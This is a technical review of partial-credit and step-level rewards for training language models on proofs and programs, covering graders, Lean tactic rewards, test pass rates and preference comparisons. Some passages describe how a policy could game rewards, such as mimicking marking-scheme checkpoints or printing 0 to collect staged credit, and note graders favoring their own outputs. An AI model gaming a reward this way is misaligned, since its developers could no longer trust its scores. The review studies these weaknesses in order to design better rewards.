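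They sampled 16 rollouts per problem after trying 4, 8 and 16. At 16, only 2–3% of problems had no successful rollout, partly because they had already removed the problems that the starting model never solved. They had also removed the easiest ones. They don't define success on the seven-point scale. If it means full marks, a binary reward would also have provided a training signal in almost every group.

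The only reward for each attempt, which could be up to 50,000 tokens long, was its total mark. QED-Nano therefore provides evidence about partial credit for whole attempts but no evidence for process rewards.

The table gives average percentage marks on two sets of proof problems and accuracy on a third set, whose problems have final answers. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
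|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation only | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Reinforcement learning added more than 11 points on ProofBench but only half a point on IMO-ProofBench, where almost all of the gain came from imitation. It also added 10 points on problems with final answers, although no training problem asked only for an answer. Search added another 17 to 18 points on the proof problems, but used about 22 times as many tokens on IMO-ProofBench.

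An experienced human evaluator reviewed a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems but rejected one solution to a 2025 IMO problem because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The starting model's proofs often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning. Qu and colleagues attribute these flaws to the model's earlier training on final answers.

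### Whether the grading made the difference

Both projects used partial credit throughout, and neither Shao and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on right-or-wrong verdicts for comparison. No published experiment appears to make this comparison for proofs in ordinary language. The results show that graded rewards can work for proofs, but not that they work better than a strict verdict from the same grader.

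The closest training experiment tests general knowledge and reasoning. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compares three rewards for GRPO: a right-or-wrong reward for the outcome, an overall quality rating, and a score built from separate criteria. The score built from separate criteria gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The right-or-wrong rewards were mostly 0, which left many groups without a signal, and the overall ratings were noisy.

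The separate criteria may have helped because they split one hard judgment into several easier ones. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write this kind of reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ is the response's score on it, and $w_k$ is its weight. Each criterion can be a yes-or-no question, so the total can be finely graded even if the grader never has to choose between a 4 and a 5. If a grader makes independent errors on the criteria, some of them also cancel in the total.

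Ma and colleagues compared graded and binary scoring for selecting proofs rather than for training models. They had OpenAI's model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and human experts marked all 464 proofs out of 7. Selecting the best of the 16 proofs for each problem would have given an average mark of 4.62. The proofs selected using ProofGrader, their system for giving marks out of 7, averaged 4.14, while those selected using a binary grader averaged 2.48.

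This difference overstates the value of the finer scale. ProofGrader also took the median of five runs and used a reference solution and a marking scheme, without which Ma and colleagues found graded scoring much less effective. Selection also favors graded scores. When all 16 proofs are incomplete, even perfect binary scores leave the choice to chance, while graded scores can identify the best incomplete proof. Training a policy to produce such proofs may not be desirable, since rewarding them can discourage attempts at complete ones.

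### Step rewards from a proof checker

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A Lean proof usually consists of *tactics*, commands that transform the statement still to be proved, called the goal, into simpler goals. Lean reports whether each tactic runs without error and accepts the proof only if no goals remain. Most developers who train models with Lean use only whether the whole proof is accepted. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) also based rewards on whether each tactic ran without error.

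Let $g(Y)$ be 1 if Lean accepts proof $Y$ and 0 if it does not. If the first error in a failed proof occurs at tactic $j$, the reward for tactic $k$ is

$$\varphi_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(Y) = 1 \\ -0.05 & \text{if } g(Y) = 0 \text{ and } k < j \\ -0.10 & \text{if } g(Y) = 0 \text{ and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

The last line penalizes every tactic after the first error, even if Lean reports no error in it, because it continues a proof that had already failed. Dropping this rule lowered results by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

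The rule suits Lean better than proofs in ordinary language, because any error makes a Lean proof fail. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts annotating written proofs to read past the first error, because it is often a harmless slip and the fatal mistake comes later.

Kim and Yun add the tactic rewards to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic:

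$$A_{i,t} = \frac{g(Y_i) - \operatorname{mean}(g)}{\operatorname{std}(g)} + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ starts tactic } k]\,\big(\varphi_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(g)\big)$$

The first token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what the policy does next. Spreading the reward over the whole tactic or putting it on the last token gave smaller gains. Kim and Yun sampled four proofs per problem. If one of the four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the advantages are:

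| Part of the proof | First token of a tactic | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any tactic in the successful proof | +2.48 | +1.73 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| From the first error onward | −0.93 | −0.58 |

A sound tactic in a failed proof still gets a large penalty, only 0.05 smaller than the penalty for the tactic that broke the proof. If all four proofs fail, the ordinary advantage is 0, so the first tokens before the error get −0.05 and those from the error onward get −0.10. The policy can then learn from a group with no successful proof, but tokens become more probable only relative to others that were penalized more. This is much weaker step-level credit than rewarding the correct beginning of an attempt.

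The table gives the share of problems that STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved at least once in 32 or 64 tries. MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics. In the third column, every tactic in a failed proof gets a reward of −0.10, so the reward doesn't show where the proof went wrong.

| Test | Outcome reward only | Equal penalties | Smaller penalty before the error |
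|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, 32 tries | 55.7% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| MiniF2F, 64 tries | 57.9% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| ProofNet, 32 tries | 17.4% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| ProofNet, 64 tries | 19.0% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

The full method beat the outcome reward by 1.2 to 1.4 points in three of the four tests and tied in the fourth. On a second model, it gained between 0.4 and 1.0 points. These effects are small, given reported standard deviations of up to 1 point. The equal penalties, which don't locate errors, produced much of the gain on MiniF2F. Locating the error added about a point on ProofNet, the only part of the improvement that clearly favors step-level information.

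One possible reason for the small gain is that a tactic can run without error and still be useless. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 IMO, which asks for all functions $f$ on the whole numbers that satisfy

$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for $a$ and $b$, simplified the results, and called a tactic for basic whole-number arithmetic. That tactic failed because it can't handle the unknown function in the goal. The earlier tactics all ran without error and got only the smaller penalty, although they brought the proof no closer to completion.

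A tactic can even leave an unprovable goal without raising an error. To prove "P or Q", a solver may choose to prove P. Lean accepts this step even if only Q is true, and the remaining goal then can't be proved. Lean therefore determines exactly whether a step is correct, which a trained PRM can only estimate, but it doesn't measure progress. One could estimate progress by sampling continuations from each intermediate goal and checking how many Lean accepts, but this takes much more computation.

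Kim and Yun present their rewards as approximate potential differences, with the probability of completing the proof as the potential. True potential differences would leave the best policy unchanged, but Kim and Yun don't claim that their rewards do. The same opening tactics get 1 each if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 each if it fails, so the reward can't come from a potential that depends only on what the policy has written so far.

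### How far graders can be trusted

Ma and colleagues built a dataset, also called ProofBench, to test graders. It contains 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof out of 7. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

ProofGrader came fairly close to that level. Its average error was 0.93 points, and 77.7% of its marks were within one point of the experts'. Much of this accuracy came from the material it worked with:

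| What o3 received, in a single run | Average error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem and the proof | 1.68 | 49.5% |
| A reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% |
| A marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% |

Without either, o3 gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. This error is dangerous because most rollouts early in training are weak. Marking schemes can also be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ones in this dataset, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme from the one the experts had used, its marks became less accurate.

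ProofGrader gave far too much credit about as often as it gave far too little. It gave too much to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. A policy could learn to exploit this by writing text that resembles each checkpoint in the scheme. It gave too little when it penalized the same flaw twice or required a justification for every small step.

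Some graders also favored their own proofs. With a marking scheme and a reference solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by an average of 1.4 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.0, while o3 slightly underrated its own. The same bias could affect DeepSeekMath-V2, because each new generator started from the verifier's parameters. Human experts graded its competition proofs, so this bias doesn't inflate those scores.

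Kong and colleagues tested graders on more advanced mathematics. Experts annotated 888 proofs written by language models, and other models judged each proof and explained their verdicts. A separate model then compared these explanations with the experts' analyses. In a human check, it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each grader rejected, first counting all rejections and then only those with an adequate explanation.

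| Grader | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.7% | 32.0% | 95.2% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to address the same problem. A binary reward for the policy depends only on the verdict, so a correct rejection for the wrong reason still produces the right reward. The reasons matter more when proofs are marked out of 7, because the size of the deduction depends on which fault the grader finds. They also matter when a policy revises its proof in response to the grader's analysis.

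The last row is relevant to QED-Nano, whose grader was the smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B. But the graders in the table had no marking scheme, and Kong and colleagues chose proofs that an earlier grader had judged inconsistently, so the error rates would probably be lower on ordinary rollouts.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader and found that rewarding its explanations improved its verdicts. It rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs when the reward covered only the verdict, and 72.1% when the reward also covered the explanation. The test contained only 94 proofs, so a few decisions account for the difference. Shao and colleagues saw better explanations but no change in the accuracy of the scores.

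Their final grader, trained on more data, reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds no decisive fault in any reading. It rejects 85.0% of flawed proofs and accepts 79.4% of valid ones. If only 5% of a policy's proofs are valid, the grader accepts about 4 valid proofs and 14 flawed ones in every 100 attempts, so nearly four in five of the rewarded proofs are wrong. If half of the policy's proofs are valid, only about one in six of the rewarded ones is wrong. The reward is therefore least reliable for weak policies, and a grader that is adequate late in training may be too lenient at the start.

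### What models can prove, and how they fail

Kong and colleagues also measured how well models from mid-2026 write proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on 200 undergraduate problems and 48.9% on 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, averaged over four independent attempts per problem. The best open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 54.0% and 40.0%. These figures are for single attempts without search and don't mark the limit of what AI can prove.

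How much partial credit can help may depend on why proofs fail. Kong and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs by their main error. In 44%, the model misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing, and in 28% it made a faulty step in the reasoning. A marking scheme would probably give few points to a proof with the wrong aim, so partial credit would often treat it much as a binary reward does. For Intern-S2-Preview, a much weaker model, faulty reasoning accounted for 46% of failures and the wrong aim for 27%. Partial credit may therefore help more when a model chooses a sensible approach but makes mistakes along the way.

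## Partial credit for computer programs

Grading a proof takes an expert or a second model, but a computer can grade a program by running it. Each unit test supplies an input and checks the output. The share of tests a program passes, its *pass rate*, therefore seems to provide partial credit with no extra work.

Some programming contests for people give partial credit, and others don't. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, each task is worth 100 points, split among subtasks. A subtask is usually an easier version of the problem, for example with smaller inputs. Under the IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025), a program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in it, so a program that fails one test can lose all the points for that subtask. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, gives no partial credit.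 Judges accept or reject each program, and the team that solves the most problems wins. Rejected attempts count only in tie-breaks, where each adds 20 minutes to a team's time if the team later solves the problem.

The IOI thus rewards a complete solution to an easier problem, while the ICPC rewards only a complete solution to the full problem. Neither scores programs by their pass rate. Suppose a task asks a yes-or-no question and has 100 tests, split into subtasks of 20, 30 and 50 tests that are worth 20, 30 and 50 points. The right answer is "no" for 60 tests, and every subtask includes tests with each answer.

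| Program | Pass rate | IOI | ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but too slow for the largest subtask | 50% | 50 points | Rejected |
| Fast, but wrong on one rare case in each subtask | 97% | 0 points | Rejected |
| Always prints "no" | 60% | 0 points | Rejected |

The pass rate gives the program that always prints "no" more credit than the slow but correct one. The IOI score avoids that mistake, but it gives no credit to the fast program, which may need only a small repair. The IOI score measures how much of the task a program already solves, which can differ from how close the program is to a full solution.

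The IOI also counts fitting a program to the test data as cheating if the program would pass significantly fewer tests from an equivalent set. Developers could check for this in training by generating new tests. That would catch memorized answers, but a program that always prints "no" would still pass about 60% of them.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained the same models with either a binary reward or the pass rate, keeping everything else the same. They used 3,521 competition problems and made 768 updates, each based on 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Each policy therefore made more than 200 attempts at a typical problem.

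They used two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 403 new problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs does.

| Base model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
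|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit brought no real gain in pass@1, and it lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons. Each drop in pass@16 is small enough to be chance. In the first row, for instance, the policy trained with the binary reward solved 15 problems that the partial-credit policy did not, and failed on 8 that the partial-credit policy solved. Since all four differences point the same way, it is unlikely that partial credit has an advantage the comparisons failed to detect, although they share the same test problems and so are not independent.

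With GRPO, rewarding the pass rate sped up learning at first, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when it divides by the standard deviation. If half the programs in a group pass 50% of the tests and the other half pass 52%, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, while RLOO gives them about −0.01 and +0.01.

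Li and colleagues compared the two GRPO policies from the first row on the training problems. The policies differed on only 97 problems in total, and 774 remained unsolved under both rewards, even though partial credit should help most on problems that a policy never solves completely.

### Why a higher pass rate can mislead

The pass rate did provide a finer signal. Of the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. They selected 392 problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed, and obtained a correct program for each from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They then made one small update based on the 16 pass rates and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct program:

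$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

Here $y_{\text{full}}$ is the correct program, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the update. The changes clustered tightly around zero. Li and colleagues examined the effect of each rollout separately on 20 problems. In many groups, some rollouts made the correct program more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely canceled.

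One of their examples shows how this can happen. The problem gives a grid of numbers and asks for a new grid in which each entry is the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12,345. For a grid containing 1, 2, 3 and 4, the answers are 24, 12, 8 and 6. For each position, an efficient program multiplies the product of the numbers before it by the product of the numbers after it. It can take remainders along the way to keep the numbers small.

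A brute-force program in the group multiplied all the numbers in the grid together, then divided the product by each number in turn. It can't take remainders before dividing, because that can lose information it needs. For example, if the grid contains only 3 and 4,115, the product is 12,345 and its remainder is 0, so the program can't recover the correct answers from the remainder. It has to keep the full product, which would have about 900,000 digits for a grid of 100,000 nine-digit numbers. The program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests.

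Suppose the second program passed 30% of the tests and the group averaged 60%. The pass-rate reward then makes the brute-force program more probable and the nearly correct one less probable, although the brute-force program needs a new algorithm and the nearly correct one needs only a small correction. If no program in the group passes every test, a binary reward leaves the policy unchanged.

To measure how common such conflicts are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if a small repair would probably fix it, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or relied on tricks that happened to pass many tests. In 57.4% of the 392 groups, the pass-rate reward made at least one harmful program more probable and at least one helpful program less probable.

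That percentage depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. The original prompt included each program's pass rate, and removing it lowered the figure to 41.9%. Other prompts and a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave between 21.5% and 38.9%. A related measure varied less: in groups with both kinds of program, a harmful program passed more tests than every helpful one 29% to 37% of the time, depending on the judge and prompt. The judge compared each program with only one correct solution, so it may have counted some promising alternatives as harmful.

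The study covers models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and short competition problems in Python. Li and colleagues kept the training settings fixed rather than tuning them for each reward. Neither GRPO nor RLOO trains a critic, the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. A critic might learn which parts of a program tend to raise the pass rate, so the result may not apply to PPO.

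### Giving harder tests more weight

Several developers have tried to make test-based credit more informative. For *MiMo* (2025), the technology company Xiaomi trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward modeled on IOI scoring. Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem and grouped the tests by difficulty, measured by how many of the resulting programs passed each test. In the strict version, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups. The soft version divides each group's points equally among its tests.

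The strict version would give little or nothing to a program that always prints "no", while a correct but slow program could still earn the points for the easier groups. Xiaomi compared both versions with an ordinary reward in a single chart. Li and colleagues note that the published description omits details needed to reproduce the method. Their approximation gave harder tests more weight but didn't require a program to pass whole groups. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, slightly below the binary reward on both.

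Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that the plain pass rate can do worse than a binary reward, and they attribute this to the number of easy tests. They counted a test as easy if over 80% of an untrained model's programs passed it. In 53% of the problems in one training collection, more than nine in ten tests were easy. A test that every program passes does no harm, because subtracting the group average cancels it. But easy tests that some programs fail can together outweigh the few hard tests because there are so many of them.

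Their method, VeRPO, gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar share, and $\delta$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The numerator favors hard tests, to a degree set by $\alpha$, and the denominator prevents a large set of similar tests from dominating.

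Suppose that 90% of programs pass each of 90 easy tests, 10% pass each of 10 hard tests, and $\alpha$ is 1. In VeRPO, one hard test then counts as much as 20 easy ones. A program that passes all the easy tests and no hard ones has a pass rate of 90%, compared with 85% for one that passes all the hard tests and 75 easy ones. VeRPO reverses this order, giving the first program a score of about 0.41 and the second about 1.24.

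VeRPO also adds a separate binary reward for passing every test. Across several benchmarks, it did better than methods that relied on a binary reward or a trained reward model, with pass@1 gains of up to 8.83 points. Li and colleagues' approximation of MiMo used fixed weights and no separate binary reward. VeRPO differs in both respects, so its better results don't show that the weights alone caused the improvement.

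### When no program passes

The pass rate can still help at the start of training, when a binary reward gives no signal. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using a programming language they adapted from a puzzle game. In one family of problems, the program has to accept a colored tape only if it contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each.

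Training with a binary reward made no progress. Training with the pass rate raised the pass rate for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues had more success when they used the pass rate only as a warm-up and then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but performance then rose sharply and the policy eventually solved nearly every problem. Each update used 768 rollouts, so even a 0.5% success rate before the rise would have given the policy about four correct programs per update to learn from.

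Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule, with the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. The resulting model scored 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost the same as with the binary reward alone. The model's initial ability probably explains much of the difference from Sun and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues' main model was already good at programming, scoring 37.6% on recent competition problems in *MiMo*'s comparison, so some of its programs earned the binary reward from the beginning. Sun and colleagues also trained on a single family of problems, where a discovery on one problem helped with all the others. In a mixed collection, the policy may seldom meet another problem where it can use what it learned from a hard one.

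The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose slightly, then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier puzzles can replace the warm-up, but only if those puzzles require similar skills. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the sequence problems, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

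If a very weak model fails every test, the pass rate is no more informative than a binary reward. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) therefore gives credit for earlier stages. A program scores 0.2 if it has valid syntax, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The share of tests passed determines the last 0.4. In the paper's benchmark, about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, and this scale rewards a model for fixing that.

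The scale is also easy to exploit. A program that only prints 0 earns 0.6 on every problem. The full reward weights this score at 0.6 and a scan for insecure code at 0.4. Such a program would pass the scan, so it would earn 0.76 out of 1 without attempting the problem.

Sijwali and Saha tested their 1.3-billion-parameter model on only 20 problems. The best policy wrote valid syntax for 60% of them, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions wrote valid syntax less often than the starting model. Sijwali and Saha didn't compare staged credit with a binary reward, so these results don't show whether the staged credit helped.

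### Functions as steps

The pass rate scores a finished program and doesn't identify the faulty part. A process reward model could identify it, but code has no obvious steps. Treating each line as a step can produce hundreds of steps, many of them meaningless on their own.

*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program, as its steps. It prompts the model to write the main function first, with an outline of its strategy, and then the helper functions for the details. The main function can't run without the helpers, so tests can't check it when the model writes it. *FunPRM* instead samples completions of the program and uses the share that are correct as the label, as *Math-Shepherd* did for mathematics.

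These labels are noisy, but tests provide reliable results for complete programs. The training method uses the reliable results to correct the noisy labels:

1. It updates the scorer with the current labels for partial programs.
2. It checks how well the updated scorer predicts the test results of complete programs.
3. It adjusts the labels for partial programs in the direction that would have made those predictions better.

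Zhang and colleagues used the scorer to choose among eight finished programs, but didn't train a policy with it. With OpenAI's o4-mini writing the programs, this selection raised accuracy on 131 recent problems from 77.1% to 80.9%. A scorer for whole programs reached 79.4%, or two fewer problems solved than with function-level scoring. Removing either the division into functions or the label correction reduced the number of problems solved by about one.

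A larger set of 454 problems gives better evidence. On it, FunPRM beat the scorer for whole programs by 0.9 to 2.7 points with four other models as programmers. Functions may therefore be useful steps, but the experiments don't show whether a policy could learn from these scores without exploiting them, for example by adding simple functions that score well. Some hard problems also need only one function, in which case the step score is a score for the whole program.

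### Long software tasks

A competition problem usually tests one algorithm on many inputs, so a program can pass most tests with the wrong algorithm. In a large software project, where full success is rarer, different tests often cover different features, so a pass rate of 60% is more likely to mean that much of the work is done.

Recent benchmarks grade long tasks in parts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives a coding agent a series of requests that build on its own earlier code, with several hours for each. It scores every request, even if an earlier one earned nothing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) grades subtasks, so an agent gets credit for partial progress even if it misses the final goal. These benchmarks measure agents' abilities, but similar grading could also supply rewards for training.

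Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, trained agents to repair real software projects and rewarded each action for the progress it made. Some tests fail at the start and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should keep passing. If $p$ is the share of the first kind that now pass and $b$ is the share of the second kind that now fail, the test score is

$$\Phi = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

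Suppose a repair has to fix four tests without breaking 200 others. The first edit fixes two tests but breaks ten, which raises the score from 0 to 0.375. The second edit restores the ten, raising the score to 0.5, and the third fixes the last two tests, bringing it to 1. Each edit earns a reward of 0.2 times the change in the score, so the three earn 0.075, 0.025 and 0.1.

The agent also gets a little credit for finding the relevant files, and earlier actions get some of the credit for later progress. Cui and colleagues add these credits to the RLOO advantage from a binary reward. Because an unsuccessful agent keeps its credit for partial progress, the method lacks the guarantee that comes with true potential differences. A full pass still earns much more than partial progress.

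The table gives success rates on two collections of software repairs, averaged over four attempts per task, and the number of turns the agent took on the first collection.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Binary reward, without progress credit | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| Credit for files but not tests | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
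| Credit for tests but not files | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| Full method | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

Progress credit added more than four points on both collections, and the agent needed about 30% fewer turns. Most of the gain came from the tests. On two benchmarks in which agents write whole projects, the method scored 3.4 and 5.1 points higher than GRPO with an outcome reward.

These results support step-level credit more than partial credit for whole attempts. Cui and colleagues didn't compare their method with a single reward at the end based on the pass rate, so the gain may depend on crediting the particular edits that changed the test results. Before training starts, their method also needs a good set of tests and a list of relevant files, which usually comes from a known correct repair.

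After every edit the agent made, Cui and colleagues repeated the edit in a second copy of the project and ran the tests there while the agent kept working. This added about two seconds to an attempt that took more than five minutes. When they gave the test score too much weight in the reward, performance fell on both repair benchmarks, possibly because the agent explored less.

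## What comparisons reveal about the size and place of credit

When a judge compares two proofs or programs instead of scoring them, the judgment can lose the *size* of the credit (how much an attempt deserves) and its *place* (which steps earned it). These losses have different causes. Comparisons lose size when judges make no errors and compare single attempts. Comparisons of complete attempts lose place, as do exact scores for complete attempts.

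### An even gamble between A and D

The four olympiad attempts score 7 for A, 5 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. Suppose one strategy always produces B, while another produces A half the time and D the other half. The second strategy averages 3.5 points, so the first, which always scores 5, is better.

Now suppose B is worth only 2 points. The order from best to worst is still A, B, C, D, so an error-free judge gives the same answers for all six pairs. But the gamble is now the better strategy. Comparing more attempts doesn't help, because the answers depend only on the order of the attempts, and any marks in that order fit them equally well.

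If a policy could reliably produce A, the order would be enough, since A is best under either set of marks. For a policy of limited ability, the choice between safe and risky approaches depends on the size of the gaps between marks. Skalse and colleagues likewise found that error-free comparisons can be insufficient for finding the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

The judge can settle the choice by comparing gambles instead of single attempts. This idea comes from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If the judge prefers getting B for certain to an even chance of A or D, B is worth more than 3.5 points. If the judge would rather have a 75% chance of A, and D otherwise, B is worth less than 5.25. Each further question can halve the remaining range. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine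 the total rewards of all attempts, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. However, the judge then has to consider probabilities as well as the quality of the proofs.

### Which steps earned the marks

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what different kinds of data reveal about the rewards for individual steps. They assume a finite number of states and actions, discounted rewards and unlimited data. The judge values a sequence of steps by the sum of its rewards. The example here omits the discount to keep the arithmetic simple.

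The marking scheme gives A's three steps 1, 4 and 2 points. Another scheme could give each attempt all its points at the last step, with 7 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. The totals would be the same, so neither exact totals nor comparisons based on them can distinguish the two schemes, even though the second gives all of B's points to its failed periodicity argument.

The two schemes differ by a potential difference, where the potential is the marks earned so far. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for steps that can occur in an attempt, exact totals leave only this kind of ambiguity. Comparisons of complete attempts with Bradley–Terry noise leave this ambiguity and only one other, which is that the totals could all be higher or lower by the same constant.

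This ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best, because potential differences never do. We can also tell from the totals which of two continuations is better. If A and B share their first two steps, their totals imply that A's third step is worth 2 points more than B's under either scheme. But we can't tell from the totals whether the shared steps earned anything.

Comparing individual steps removes the ambiguity. Suppose judges compare each step of A with taking no step, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the marks as scores. The table shows how often they would prefer the first option.

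| Comparison | Marks spread over the steps | All marks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality over no step | 73% | 50% |
| Boundedness over no step | 98% | 50% |
| Periodicity over no step | 88% | 99.9% |
| All of A over all of D | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Only the comparison of complete attempts gives the same result under both schemes. If judges prefer a step to no step with probability $p$, the reward for that step is

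$$r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For periodicity, $p = 0.88$ gives a reward of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the noise level is known, comparisons of fragments (any runs of consecutive steps) determine the reward for every possible step. Judgments therefore fail to show which steps earned the credit because they cover whole attempts, not because they are comparisons.

Real judges may not meet the conditions for this result. Skalse and colleagues note that it depends on very flexible comparisons, including comparisons with an empty fragment. Judges must also value a fragment only for the rewards it contains. A mathematician comparing two partial proofs might instead prefer the one that looks easier to finish. That preference would reflect the probability of success rather than the marks earned so far.

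Error-free comparisons of fragments also show which steps earn a reward above zero and which of two steps earns more. In some environments they also show relative sizes, for example when a judge considers one step exactly as good as two others combined. In others, they show only the order of the step rewards and which are zero.

### How errors reveal size

Judges who make errors can provide more information about the size of the gap between two answers than judges who don't. An error-free judge prefers A to B every time, whether A is better by 2 points or 5. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model make fewer errors as the gap grows, so the gap can be estimated from their error rate.

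| Comparison | Noisy judges, B worth 5 | Noisy judges, B worth 2 | Error-free judges, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| B over C | 98% | 73% | 100% |
| C over D | 73% | 73% | 100% |

With enough noisy judgments, a learner can tell the two cases apart and choose correctly between B and the gamble. But large gaps take many judgments to measure. For a 4-point gap, 100 judgments of the same pair would contain about two errors, and the estimated gap would have a standard error of roughly 0.75 points. For the 7-point gap between A and D, judges would make about one error in 1,100 comparisons. A hundred judgments would probably contain no errors, so the learner could tell that the gap is large but couldn't estimate its size.

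Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one judgment of each pair. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. But it must then infer which pairs are similar, and it can confuse a small improvement with a large one.

The error rate also measures how easy a difference is to see, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both corrections a similar value.

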